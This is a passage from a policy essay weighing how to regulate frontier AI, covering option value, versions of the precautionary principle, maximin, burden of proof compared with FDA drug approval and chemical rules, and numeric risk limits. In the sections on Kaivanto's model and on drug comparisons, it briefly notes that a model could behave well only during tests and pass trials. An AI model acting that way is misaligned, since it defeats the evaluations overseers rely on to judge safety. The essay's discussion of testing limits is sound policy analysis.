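A lost technological lead is a more serious problem, because a rival can eliminate the option while the regulator waits. Suppose a rival might release an equivalent model during the year, with the same second-year consequences for everyone. Waiting is worth $12 billion if the rival holds back and nothing on average if the rival releases, so waiting is worse than releasing now if the chance of a rival release is above 1 in 6. But the same concern counts against publishing weights, since rivals can download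 them.

Opponents of early AI laws argue that waiting to regulate has option value too. *The Value of Waiting*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, contends that legislators should often wait to see where problems arise. The Center for Growth and Opportunity's *Real Options Analysis Could Help Improve Regulatory Decisions* asks agencies to consider how easily they could revoke a rule. Both have a point, since laws create agencies and interest groups that resist repeal. But repealing a bad law is still possible, unlike recalling published model weights or reversing a pandemic. An argument based on reversibility therefore supports delaying whichever step is harder to undo, which for the gravest harms is usually releasing the model.

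### Proposals to keep options open

Gibson and Tang (2025), in *Challenges in assessing the impacts of regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, recommend treating regulation as a "real option", the finance term for an investment that the investor can later delay, expand, revise or abandon. A government would adopt a rule, monitor its effects and reopen the decision as evidence arrived. They also generally recommend erring on the side of caution. The International Center for Law & Economics suggests a stricter version, in which AI rules would expire unless the government renewed them. Automatic expiry makes sense for rules about ordinary harms, but it is riskier for a rule against a rare disaster, because legislators can't easily tell whether years without one show that the rule is working or that it was never needed.

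*Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) argues that governments should avoid heavy regulation for now and spend lavishly on the ability to regulate later. Winter and Bullock assume that AI as transformative as the Industrial Revolution may arrive within ten years, that nobody knows what it will do, that its military uses will eventually force governments to oversee it, and that competent agencies take years to build. Their proposed measures include reporting requirements, whistleblower protection, government testing before release, and legal definitions that officials can update quickly. They argue that such a measure would be worth its cost even if there were a 95% chance that the money would be wasted.

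The proposal makes a persuasive case for preparation. In the invented example, the difference between $10 billion and $22 billion depends on having the ability to notice the danger and the power to withdraw the model, and a government can't acquire either in a week. The claim that almost any expense is justified is weaker, because it rests on a huge benefit multiplied by a probability that nobody has estimated. Winter and Bullock also prefer to presume that new technologies do more good than harm, as they usually have in the past. But few past technologies could have killed most of humanity, and if one had, we probably wouldn't be here to observe it.

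Winter and Bullock's strategy also does more to preserve the government's options than society's. They would delay binding limits until the need is clear, which works if the warning comes early and the dangerous step is reversible. The short web version of their essay lists six kinds of measure, including voluntary standards for protecting model weights against theft, but none of the six would by itself stop a developer from publishing the weights.

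## The precautionary principle and worst-case reasoning

If a government waits for clear evidence before it sets binding limits, the first clear evidence may be the disaster itself. West Germany faced this problem in the 1970s with acid rain and the pollution of the North Sea, and its response developed into the precautionary principle. That term now covers rules so different that a person can reasonably support one and reject another.

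### Three versions

In *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, Kaivanto (2025) selects three of the more than twenty published definitions of the precautionary principle, ordered from least to most strict.

| Version | Threat | Evidence | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak: Rio Declaration, 1992 | Serious or irreversible damage | Less than full scientific certainty | Do not use the uncertainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures |
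| Strong: Wingspread Statement, 1998 | Any harm to health or the environment | Some causes and effects not fully established | Take precautions; whoever proposes the activity bears the burden of proof |
| Super-strong: testimony to the US Senate, 2002 | Significant damage to health or the environment | Uncertainty about the damage or its likelihood | Prevent the activity until science shows that the damage will not occur |

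The weak version of the precautionary principle, found in the Rio Declaration that governments adopted at a UN conference, holds only that scientific uncertainty is no excuse for inaction. Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, considers this a truism, but a useful one, since some people do demand certainty. In a 1998 poll, nearly a fifth of Americans agreed that nobody should take costly steps against global warming until its danger was certain. The declaration also leaves room for balancing because it covers only "cost-effective" measures. Under this version, a government could not refuse to require incident reports from AI companies merely because AI has never caused a catastrophe, but it could refuse because the reports would cost more than they were worth.

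Kaivanto explains why the precautionary principle, though a truism, needs to be stated. In many fields, scientists accept that an effect is real only if chance alone would produce such data less than 5% of the time, and they use the same cutoff whatever is at stake. A regulator facing a grave harm should often act on weaker evidence. Kaivanto argues that nobody would need the principle if scientists published probabilities and regulators weighed them against the stakes.

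The Wingspread Statement, by 32 scientists, philosophers, lawyers and activists, treats uncertainty as a reason to act. It covers minor harms as well as serious ones, and it mentions neither costs nor which precautions to take. The president of the environmental group Friends of the Earth gave the third version while speaking about human cloning. It calls for a ban, and its standard of proof is higher than "beyond a reasonable doubt". No AI company could show that a model will never contribute to significant damage, so this version would ban every frontier model.

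### Sunstein's objection

Sunstein objects that the strong version of the precautionary principle gives no direction. Regulation has dangers too, so a regulator who must act against every possible danger is not allowed to regulate, leave things alone, or do anything in between.

In 2001 the US government was deciding whether to lower the limit on arsenic in drinking water from 50 parts per billion to 10. The lower limit would cost more than $200 million a year and save between 5 and 112 lives. But the head of the EPA warned that the cost of removing arsenic had forced some water companies to close, and that their customers had then dug wells with even more arsenic in them. The strong version of the precautionary principle therefore counts against both limits. It also counts against nuclear power, because of accidents, and against banning nuclear power, because utilities would burn more coal.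 With AI, a ban on stronger models might prevent an engineered pandemic, but it might also prevent the discovery of a vaccine against a natural one.

People still feel that the principle guides them, and Sunstein attributes this to habits of mind. People dislike losses more than they like equal gains, assume that nature is kind, and focus on whichever dangers come easily to mind. Governments are also selective about which risks they guard against. European regulators have been stricter than American ones about hormones in beef, while American regulators have been stricter about mad cow disease in donated blood.

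Sunstein's paralysis objection defeats any rule that treats every conceivable danger as a reason to act. But it assumes the rule requires very little evidence of danger. If the rule requires more, fewer side effects of precautions count as threats, and some precautions become permissible again.

The philosopher Daniel Steel builds on this in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2014) by requiring precautions to be proportional in two ways. A precaution must be consistent, meaning that it must not create a threat that the regulator would have to prevent under the same rule and at the same level of evidence. It must also be efficient, meaning that it has the least harmful side effects of the consistent precautions.

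Suppose a regulator acts on any scientifically credible route to 10 million deaths. A permanent ban on stronger AI might fail Steel's consistency test, because a natural pandemic that better AI could have stopped is also a credible route to 10 million deaths. A requirement to test each model for help with making pathogens would pass, since it is hard to see how several weeks of testing could kill millions. If the regulator demanded stronger evidence, the ban might also pass, or the danger from AI might no longer meet the threshold for action. Steel's test makes the principle usable, but someone still has to choose that threshold.

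### Gardiner's conditions for maximin

*A core precautionary principle* (2006), by the philosopher Stephen Gardiner, tries another way to narrow the principle, which is to specify when a regulator may look only at the worst case. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, quotes its opening example, in which option A brings either $100 or a bullet and option B brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Under maximin, one chooses B because a slap is better than a bullet. Sunstein notes that A might be the better choice if it were 99.99999% likely to bring the $100 and B were almost certain to bring the slap. So the example supports maximin only for someone who doesn't know the odds.

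Gardiner takes three conditions from the political philosopher John Rawls, who used maximin in arguments about justice:

- The person choosing has no reliable probabilities.
- They care little about any gain above the minimum that the cautious option secures.
- The other options could lead to outcomes that hardly anyone could accept.

Gardiner adds that the threats must be credible, which excludes merely imagined dangers. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) replies that these conditions don't capture what people mean by precaution. It describes precaution as a collection of practices, like those of ship navigation, that can't be ranked from weak to strong. That may be right about the word "precaution", but a regulator still needs to know when it is reasonable to consider only the worst outcome.

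Frontier AI easily meets the third condition, since the possible outcomes include extinction. It meets the first only in part. Nobody has a well-founded probability of extinction, but the groups of forecasters and researchers discussed earlier mostly gave medians between 0.38% and 10%. Sunstein calls such a range bounded uncertainty and recommends break-even analysis when there is enough data for it. A regulator who has no range, or has good reason to distrust the available one, has a stronger case for maximin.

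The second condition causes the most trouble, because the size of the forgone gains depends on the precaution. The filter Anthropic added to Fable 5 blocks some harmless coding requests, and few people would risk a catastrophe to get those back. A delay of some months mostly postpones gains. A permanent ban on stronger models could prevent cures, longer lives and an escape from poverty. A comfortable person might care little about a tenfold rise in income, but it would matter a great deal to a farmer living on $3 a day, as a cure would to anyone with a fatal disease.

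Caution must also secure the minimum. If one country refuses a model and another releases an equivalent, people in the first country lose the benefits and still face the same worst case, so maximin gives that country no reason to refuse. Refusing secures the minimum only if other developers also hold back, or if the danger comes from that particular model.

Maximin also ranks a precaution no higher than doing nothing if it makes a catastrophe less likely but still possible, as in the invented release decision. This is true even of precautions that sacrifice little, which fit the second condition best. Maximin instead favours refusal, which may forgo the most. The conditions and the rule support the same precaution only where a narrow restriction rules out the catastrophic outcome and sacrifices little. Denying the public a model's most detailed help with engineering viruses might qualify,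 provided that nobody could get around the restriction and that vaccine researchers could get access another way.

### Giving extra weight to catastrophe

*The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein 2006) proposes replacing the strong version of the precautionary principle with precautions against the worst case when catastrophe is possible. It gives three grounds. People sometimes underestimate the expected loss from a catastrophe. Politicians put off precautions that have immediate costs and much later benefits. Regulators sometimes can't assign probabilities to the possible outcomes. The first two grounds are reasons to correct common mistakes in cost-benefit balancing, and only the third could justify going beyond it.

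Sunstein (2020) argues in *Maximin* that maximin is in general "a terrible idea for regulatory policy", though it can be attractive in four situations. In two of them, the worst case is either fairly likely or so bad that even a tiny chance of it matters, so ordinary expected value may already favour removing it. In the other two, the risk has fat tails or no probabilities are available at all. Even then, removing the worst case may cost too much, create new dangers of unknown size, or rule out a "miracle", Sunstein's term for an extraordinarily good outcome whose probability is low or unknown.

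AI's advocates promise miraculous benefits. A society that postpones those benefits can usually have them later, although people who die in the meantime cannot. Extinction, however, is permanent. This difference justifies giving the worst case some extra weight, but not considering it alone.

The philosopher Lara Buchak explores intermediate rules of this kind in *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023). Buchak bases the precautionary principle on aversion to risk, which can apply even when the probabilities are known, rather than on aversion to unknown probabilities. Suppose the regulator in the invented release decision gave every chance of disaster twice its usual weight. It would then order the delay when the chance was above about 1 in 3,300, compared with 1 in 1,700 under plain balancing, and refuse release above about 1 in 210, compared with 1 in 106. A legislature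 could debate whether a factor of two was right. The regulator would still need a probability, but it would not have to ignore the $500 billion of benefit.

### Tokson and Howell on AI

Tokson argues for maximin when a new technology carries a nontrivial but uncertain risk of catastrophe, and considers AI a prime example. He prefers meaningful regulation now to a wait-and-see approach. In September 2024, he called California's SB 1047, which would have imposed basic safety requirements on frontier developers, a small step in the right direction. The governor vetoed the bill later that month.

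Maximin is an odd argument for SB 1047, which would have made catastrophe less likely without ruling it out. Tokson also accepts that regulation could be unjustified if policymakers thought the lost benefits of innovation would probably outweigh the harms, which is a balancing test. In practice, his position looks more like balancing with extra weight on catastrophe, and his case is stronger when read that way.

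Bronwyn Howell, who studies regulation at the American Enterprise Institute, thinks precaution suits medicines better than generative AI. In the interview *Regulating AI* (Pethokoukis and Howell, 2024), she explains that a drug company knows roughly who its product could harm, namely the people who take it, and can test for that harm. Nobody knows everything an AI model can do, and the developer of an openly published model doesn't control its users. Rules written in advance may therefore block harmless uses, miss the real danger and leave the public with a false sense of security.

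Howell compares such rules to the old requirement that a man with a flag walk in front of each motor car. Officials were thinking of runaway horses, although a car was easier to control than a horse. Pedestrians learned to watch for the flag and were unprepared for fast cars once the flags were gone. Howell also worries that compliance costs would drive out all but the largest companies, and notes that developers already have reasons to avoid harming people. As evidence that things were going well, she cites a Stanford count of 123 harmful AI incidents in 2023, a tiny number relative to how much AI was used.

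That count is reassuring about frequent harms, but it is almost no evidence about catastrophe. A technology could cause very few incidents each year and still have a 1% chance of a disaster that killed millions. Ignorance about what a model can do makes a detailed rule likely to target the wrong risks, but it also makes it harder to trust that a release is safe. AEI's *The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (2024) favours case-based rules for specific applications. Those work for a hiring tool or a medical chatbot, where somebody has chosen the application and can be held responsible for it. But when a terrorist asks a general model for help with a pathogen, no regulator has reviewed that use.

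Howell's argument is most persuasive against long lists of required safeguards that officials draw up before anyone understands the technology. It is weaker against a duty to test for a few specified dangers, because the regulator then learns something about the model even if its first guess was wrong.

### When to stop, monitor or allow

Kaivanto offers a way to choose among a ban, a trial and a release. A regulator can make two mistakes: it can stop a harmless technology or allow a harmful one. Before any test results arrive, the regulator compares them with this ratio:

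(chance of harmless × cost of wrongly stopping) / (chance of harmful × cost of wrongly allowing)

When the ratio is very low, the regulator should stop the technology without waiting for more evidence, which is how Kaivanto interprets the weak precautionary principle. When it is very high, the regulator should allow the technology, which matches a weak version of the "innovation principle" that industry groups have promoted in Brussels. In between, the regulator should monitor the technology and decide based on the evidence. The width of this middle range depends on how well the tests distinguish harmful technology from harmless technology.

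The table applies the model to the invented release decision, where wrongly refusing an AI model costs $500 billion in lost benefits and a disaster costs $100 trillion. A harmful AI model scores worse than a harmless one 56% of the time on the weak test, barely better than chance, and 92% of the time on the strong test. The regulator skips the test only if its result would have less than a 1% chance of changing the decision, both when the AI model is harmful and when it is harmless.

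| Chance that the model causes the disaster | Ratio | Weak test | Strong test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 (optimistic team) | 50 | Allow | Monitor |
| 1 in 1,000 (original example) | 5 | Allow | Monitor |
| 1 in 50 (pessimistic team) | 0.25 | Stop | Monitor |

With the weak test, the optimists want to release the model and the pessimists want to ban it, and no likely result would change either side's mind. Kaivanto predicts this kind of polarisation when people lose trust in the science. With the strong test, the two sides still disagree about the danger but agree on what to do next.

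Kaivanto doubts that the model can guide decisions about foundation models, because they have so many uses that nobody can list all the costs of a mistake. Interest groups would contest every number, and people who regard some harm as beyond price would give it an infinite cost. An incomplete list of costs matters less when tests are good. With the strong test, the regulator should still monitor even if the ratio of 5 is wrong by a factor of 100 in either direction. The tests may be the real obstacle. Researchers can measure whether an AI model gives useful help with a pathogen, but one that behaves well only during testing could pass almost any trial.

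### What precaution has cost

In the European Environment Agency's *Late Lessons from Early Warnings* (2013), Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner examined the common criticism that precaution leads to expensive responses to imaginary dangers. Of 88 cases that critics had described as false alarms, they found only four in which a regulator had acted and later evidence showed that the danger was not real. In one, the US government vaccinated more than 40 million people in 1976 against a swine flu epidemic that never came. The others involved saccharin, food irradiation and a maize disease. In most of the remaining cases, the danger was real, scientists were still undecided, or nobody had regulated anything.

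Four is a strikingly low number, given that the critics had chosen the cases themselves. But the review did not count undecided cases as false alarms, although some may turn out to be, and the agency had long argued for precaution. The reviewers also did not start from a list of all warnings, so their result is not an estimate of how often warnings prove false. And a precaution against a real danger can still do more harm than good, as Sunstein's objection suggests, but the review was not designed to measure this.

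Precautions can themselves cause harm. After the accident at Fukushima in 2011, Japan shut down its reactors and burned more imported fossil fuel, and electricity prices rose by as much as 38% in some regions. In *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2019) used the differences between regions to estimate how much the higher prices reduced electricity use and how many more people died in very cold weather as a result. They estimate about 1,280 extra deaths from 2011 to 2014 in 21 cities with 28% of Japan's population. That is slightly more than the roughly 1,230 deaths they attribute to the evacuation around the plant, which was also a precaution. Cheaper heating for poor and elderly people might have prevented many of the deaths from cold, even with the reactors closed.

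Germany closed about half of its nuclear capacity after the same accident. *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2022) used hourly data from power plants and a machine-learning model to estimate how each plant would have run without the policy. Coal plants and imports replaced most of the lost electricity. The net cost to society was €3 billion to €8 billion a year, most of it from deaths caused by air pollution. An earlier version of the study put the cost at about $12 billion a year and the deaths at about 1,100.

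A break-even calculation makes the German decision hard to defend. Assuming a major accident would cost €500 billion, the closures were worth their cost only if they prevented at least one every 60 to 170 years. By 2011 the world's reactors had run for roughly 15,000 reactor-years with two major accidents, at Chernobyl and Fukushima. At that rate, the eight reactors Germany closed first would have had one about every 900 years.

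This is good evidence that a precaution can kill people and that a regulator should count those deaths. It is much weaker evidence about catastrophes that have never happened, because the calculation depends on 15,000 reactor-years of experience and on accidents whose harm people can estimate. If the worst accident could kill 10 million people, the same closures would be justified at a yearly risk of roughly 1 in 12,000, and no operating record could show whether the true risk was higher or lower.

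A review of false alarms has a similar limit, because it can only include warnings that somebody later checked. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 for fear of misuse. It released the model that November after seeing no strong evidence of misuse, and the fear now looks exaggerated. People can say so only because OpenAI released the model. If a company withholds a model that could help to start a pandemic, and no pandemic follows, it may be impossible to tell whether the precaution saved millions of lives or none.

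## Who must prove safety before release

The burden of proof determines who must produce evidence about whether an AI model is dangerous, and what happens to the model if nobody can. A company may release its model until the regulator proves it dangerous if the burden is on the regulator, but has to prove the model safe before releasing it if the burden is on the company.

Choosing who bears the burden of proof is separate from choosing between cost-benefit balancing and hard constraints. Suppose two regulators both balance costs and benefits. In the invented release decision, with delay ruled out, both would refuse the model if they knew that the chance of disaster was above about 1 in 200, but their experts can't agree whether it is 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 50. The first regulator has to prove that the model is dangerous and can't, so the company releases it. The second requires the company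 to prove that the model is safe, which the company can't do, so the model stays unreleased. The burden of proof matters under a hard risk limit too, since a limit of 1 in 5,000 would block this model only if the company had to show that it met the limit.

### Why regulators fear one error more

Regulators are blamed more for approving something harmful than for refusing something beneficial. Journalists can identify and write about the people hurt by a bad approval, while those who die because a product never arrived go unnoticed. FEE's *A Deadly Caution* (2015) calls these unseen deaths an "invisible graveyard".

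Seidman's 1977 article *The Politics of Policy Analysis* quotes the head of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the American drug regulator, as saying that the agency could not find a single congressional hearing in its history about a failure to approve a drug. Hearings that criticized an approval were so common that the staff had not tried to count them. An official who wants to avoid criticism from Congress will therefore ask for more evidence than the balance of harms justifies.

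### Thalidomide and the cost of caution

Until 1962, an American drug company could start selling a new drug if it sent the FDA evidence that the drug was safe and the agency did not reject the application within sixty days. The company did not have to show that the drug worked.

Thalidomide, a sedative, caused severe deformities in thousands of babies, mostly in Europe. One FDA medical officer, Frances Kelsey, kept it off the American market by repeatedly insisting that the company had not tested it properly. Even so, the company had given 2.5 million "experimental" tablets to 1,200 doctors, who did not have to tell patients it was experimental. About 20,000 Americans received the drug, and ten babies were born with deformities as a result.

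Congress reversed the default in 1962. A company now tests a drug in the laboratory and on animals, then asks the FDA for permission to test it on people. Phase I trials check for basic toxicity, usually in healthy volunteers, and Phases II and III test safety and effectiveness in patients. The company then submits everything to the FDA and may sell the drug only if the agency approves it. Applications grew accordingly, with one manufacturer's going from 27 pages in 1938 to about 72,000 in 1968.

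Companies introduced an average of 42 drugs with new active ingredients a year between 1951 and 1962, but only 16 a year from 1963 to 1970. In 1973, the economist Sam Peltzman estimated that the new law saved patients about $100 million a year on useless drugs, but cost them $300 million to $400 million a year through fewer new drugs and less information, and about $50 million a year through weaker competition.

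FDA officials replied that the decline had begun before 1962, but Peltzman had allowed for that. They also said that the number of important new drugs had held steady, which depends on what counts as important. A better objection is that Peltzman inferred a drug's value from how much of it people bought, although doctors choose the drugs and often choose badly. Britain's drug industry also became less productive in those years, so the law probably explains only part of the decline.

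The pharmacologist William Wardell made a stronger case by comparing individual drugs in Britain and the United States, and concluded that Americans had lost more than they gained from the extra caution. The FDA had approved no new heart drugs between 1968 and 1972, largely because one official could block them, and in 1974 it retracted its denials of a lag. But practolol, one of two British drugs that Peltzman had cited to a Senate committee, turned out to damage some patients' eyes, and its maker withdrew it from general use in the mid-1970s.

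Refusing to approve a product can also push people toward a worse one. Mulligan (2021), in *Peltzman Revisited*, points out that before the FDA approves a treatment, many patients use unproven ones outside the agency's control. The same could happen with AI if people who can't get a tested model download an untested one.

### Approval on partial evidence

Since 1992, the FDA has offered accelerated approval for drugs against serious diseases, which spreads the burden of proof over time. A company can first rely on a surrogate endpoint, a measurement such as tumour size that is reasonably likely to predict whether patients will live longer or feel better. It must then confirm that benefit after the drug is on sale.

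The weak part of the FDA's system is follow-up after approval. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) cites a study of all drugs the FDA approved in 2008. Five years later, companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments to do further studies. With Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth, the FDA took about four years to end sales after the confirmatory trial found no benefit. Once a product is on the market, the burden of proof moves back to the regulator in practice.

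### How strict the test should be

A drug usually has to pass a statistical test that a useless drug would pass 2.5% of the time. Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, calculated what that percentage should be for each of 25 deadly diseases.

They compared the harm from taking a useless drug with the harm from missing an effective one, on a scale where death counts as 1. They used national data on the side effects of medical treatment to set the harm from a useless drug at 0.07 per patient for every disease. The harm from missing an effective drug equals the severity of the disease, given existing treatments. They then found the trial size and pass mark that minimise total expected harm, including harm to patients in the trial and harm to everyone else from the delay.

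| Disease | Severity | Best chance of passing a useless drug | Patients in each half of the trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 27.9% | 1,027 |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 16.6% | 1,300 |
| Ischaemic heart disease | 0.12 | 3.3% | 2,028 |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 1.3% | 2,387 |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.2% | 2,414 |

So the usual 2.5% threshold is far too strict for pancreatic cancer and somewhat too lax for prostate cancer. In the published version of the study, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) give optimal thresholds of 23.9% to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer.

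The exact figures depend on Montazerhodjat and Lo's assumption that half of all drugs entering these trials work. If only one in ten did, the best error rate to allow for pancreatic cancer, in a trial of the same size, would drop from about 28% to about 8%. An easier test would probably also attract weaker drugs. The FDA has been slow to move in this direction. Its recent draft guidance covers Bayesian trials, which combine new results with earlier evidence, and the first option it lists for judging success is calibration to the conventional error rate, according to the blog post *fda guidance on bayesian clinical trials* (2026).

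Still, the calculation shows that balancing can set the burden of proof. Suppose the regulator in the hypothetical release decision uses the strong test from Kaivanto's model, assigns the same losses to each mistake as before, and chooses the pass mark that minimizes expected loss.

| Chance that the model would cause the disaster | Dangerous models that pass | Safe models that fail |
|---|---|---|
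| 1 in 10,000 (optimistic team) | 83% | 0.2% |
| 1 in 1,000 (original example) | 42% | 4% |
| 1 in 50 (pessimistic team) | 4% | 38% |

Cost-benefit balancing can justify either default, depending on how likely a model is to be dangerous, which nobody knows. If the optimists' estimate is used, the regulator should allow nearly every release unless the test result is alarming, while the pessimists' estimate would require the company to show a convincingly good result first.

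A more practical reason to put at least part of the burden on the company is that it has the model, the staff and the test results. But a duty to produce evidence is much lighter than a duty to prove safety, as chemical regulation shows.

### Chemicals in America and Europe

Under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, the EPA had to show that a chemical was dangerous before it could restrict it. About 62,000 chemicals already in use could stay in use. Before ordering a company to test one, the agency generally had to find that it might present an unreasonable risk or that people were heavily exposed to it, and such findings are hard to make without tests. In about three decades, the EPA required tests of roughly 200 existing chemicals and restricted five, including asbestos, though a court struck down most of the asbestos ban. A company with a new chemical had to give 90 days' notice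 and could proceed if the agency did nothing. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2005 that only about 15% of those notices contained any health or safety test data.

The European Union reversed this in 2007 with a regulation called REACH, whose principle is "no data, no market". Anyone who makes or imports more than a tonne of a chemical a year must register it and supply information about its hazards, and higher volumes require more tests. By the last main deadline, in 2018, companies had registered more than 21,000 substances.

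Europe got more information, at a cost to industry of billions of euros. The quality was uneven. A German government review found that about a third of the files it checked on high-volume chemicals did not meet the data requirements. There is much less evidence about health, because diseases caused by chemicals can take decades to appear and usually have other causes too.

REACH also requires less of companies than its slogan suggests. A company can normally start selling a chemical a few weeks after registering it, even if no one has judged it safe. European authorities must still show that an ordinary chemical poses an unacceptable risk before they can restrict it. A company needs permission for each use only if the chemical falls under one of about 60 entries on a list of especially hazardous substances. The United States now goes further on new chemicals. Since 2016, the EPA has had to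 reach a decision on each one before manufacture begins, and companies complain of long delays.

### Licences for AI

Proposals for frontier AI range from requiring developers to disclose information to requiring approval before release. In 2023, the psychologist Gary Marcus asked Congress for an agency like the FDA that would weigh risks and benefits before large-scale releases. Anderljung and colleagues suggested that governments might eventually require a licence to release a frontier model, and perhaps another to develop one. They suggested this only for the most dangerous activities, and only where milder rules seemed inadequate.

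California's SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024, was milder than a licensing requirement because no official had to approve a release. It mainly covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write a safety plan, be able to shut the model down and hire outside auditors. They could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling mass casualties or comparable harm. Each company would have judged its own evidence, and the state's attorney general would have had to prove any violation in court. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, partly because he thought the cost of training was a poor guide to danger. That objection concerns which models the bill covered, and it would apply equally to a law that required developers to prove safety.

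Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had mixed feelings about SB 1047, fearing that a law written too early would require useless paperwork and miss the real dangers. He backed disclosure laws instead. In June 2026, Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, declared that disclosure was no longer enough, citing the ability of Anthropic's own Mythos models to find security flaws. Amodei wants frontier AI regulated more like aircraft:

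- Outside experts would test every model above a threshold of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three.
- The government could block or reverse a release, but only because of those four dangers and with protection against political favouritism.
- Developers would have to secure their models' weights and promptly report safety incidents.

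The essay leaves the burden of proof unclear. In one place, Amodei wants the government to block models that "do not meet high standards of safety", which would require companies to show that their models meet those standards. In another, the government may block a model if an assessment finds that it presents unacceptable risks, so a model could be released after an inconclusive test. Many tests for catastrophic risks will be inconclusive, so this ambiguity may matter more than anything else in the proposal. Amodei also has a commercial interest, since a large company can afford testing more easily than a small rival, though the threshold would exempt most small developers.

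The White House briefly seemed to favour a stricter default. In May 2026 its economic adviser Kevin Hassett said that future models might be released once "proven safe, just like an FDA drug", according to Bloomberg Government's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026). The executive order President Trump signed on June 2 instead set up a voluntary scheme. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* explains that developers may give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before trusted partners receive it. An earlier draft had allowed 90 days, and Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) reports that the White House had cancelled a signing in May for fear of slowing American companies. Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier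 Models* (2026) notes that the order includes a clause saying the scheme must not be read as authorising mandatory licensing.

The pressure here was the opposite of what the FDA faced. Nobody had yet died in an AI catastrophe, while the companies that a delay would hurt were well known and had access to the president. The government could still stop a release, and ten days after the order it used separate powers to restrict Fable 5 and Mythos 5. In October the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) urged that acceptance of AI systems rest on verifiable evidence rather than faith in institutions.

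### Where the comparison with drugs fails

The FDA can judge a drug for one disease at a time. An official told Seidman in the 1970s that thalidomide would be on sale if it cured leukaemia. The FDA later approved it for a complication of leprosy in 1998 and for multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, in 2006, with strict controls to keep it from pregnant women. A general AI model may tutor a child, write software and answer a terrorist's questions on the same day, so no single group of users has both the benefits and the risks. Restricting access can partly separate these users, as when Anthropic gave Mythos 5 only to trusted partners. But AI has no equivalent of the doctors and pharmacists who control who gets a drug. Customers can also modify a model or connect it to new tools, and Carpenter and Ezell point out that a regulator would have to decide when the result counts as a new product.

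A bigger difficulty is that testing can miss rare harms. If 3,000 patients take a drug and none has a particular side effect, the company can be about 95% confident that the effect strikes fewer than 1 patient in 1,000. Rarer effects show up after approval, when they harm a few people and the FDA can respond. With frontier AI, the rare event is the main concern. After a million harmless test conversations, a developer could be equally confident only that fewer than about 1 in 330,000 leads to disaster. A billion conversations after release could still cause 3,000 disasters.

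No trial can measure that risk directly, so testers look for dangerous abilities, such as whether a model helps a novice make a pathogen. These tests work like surrogate endpoints, but nobody can run a trial to confirm them. They also cover only dangers that somebody has thought of. Carpenter and Ezell compare them to the stress tests that regulators ran on financial institutions before 2008, which did not include a sharp enough fall in house prices. A model may also behave better in tests than in use. A bad result is still good grounds for refusing a release. But because even a good result falls well short of proof that a model is safe, a law that required such proof would amount to a ban.

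A duty to supply specified test results, as under REACH, avoids that problem because a company can meet it without having to prove something that can't be proved. The regulator could then demand more where a mistake would be permanent. A company that wanted to publish a model's weights might have to show that its safeguards would still work after others modified the model, while one that kept the model on its own servers would only have to submit its results and keep monitoring. Few companies can afford the huge data centres needed to train a frontier model, so these rules would be easier to enforce than rules for thousands of small firms. Carpenter and Ezell think that the conditions for full approval may not exist yet, but that regulators could create them through experience, as the FDA did over most of a century. They concede that a severe enough disaster might leave no chance to learn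 from it.

Approval before release may also come too late. An unsold drug endangers almost nobody, but a finished AI model can do harm before release if thieves copy its weights or the company uses it internally. Anderljung and colleagues therefore consider a licence for development as well. American aircraft makers similarly need a special certificate to fly an experimental plane, and laboratories must register and pass security checks before they handle the most dangerous pathogens. A development licence could require protection against theft and a risk assessment before each large training run. But the finished model could not yet be tested, so the regulator would have to judge the company's precautions while knowing very little about what the model would be able to do.

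## Numerical limits on risk in air, food, workplace and nuclear regulation

A company that must prove its product safe needs to know how much risk is allowed. Legislators have often set a numerical limit, or told a regulator to set one, and barred or restricted the weighing of costs. The main American and British examples follow, from strictest to loosest.

| Where | Rule for setting the limit | Main figures | Where cost comes in |
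|---|---|---|---|
| Food additives and colourings | Nothing that causes cancer | Zero | Nowhere |
| Outdoor air | Level that protects health | Ozone, 0.070 parts per million; fine particles, 9 micrograms per cubic metre | Deadlines and methods |
| Workplaces | Significant risks, cut as far as feasible | Benzene, 1 part per million; cotton dust, 200 to 750 micrograms per cubic metre | What the industry can survive |
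| American reactors | Small share of everyday risk | 0.1% of the risk of death from other accidents or other causes of cancer | Upgrades beyond the legal minimum |
| British industry | Tolerable risk | 1 in 5,000 a year for an accident that kills 50 or more | All risks between the ceiling and the negligible |

### Zero risk in food

In 1958 Congress banned any food additive found to cause cancer in people or animals, and in 1960 it extended the ban to colourings. Both bans are known as the Delaney Clause. The health secretary, Arthur Flemming, had testified that nobody knew how to set a safe dose of a carcinogen, and that people were already exposed to too many carcinogens they couldn't avoid. For a dye, this is close to a cost-benefit argument, because a brighter lipstick is worth so little that almost any risk of cancer outweighs it.

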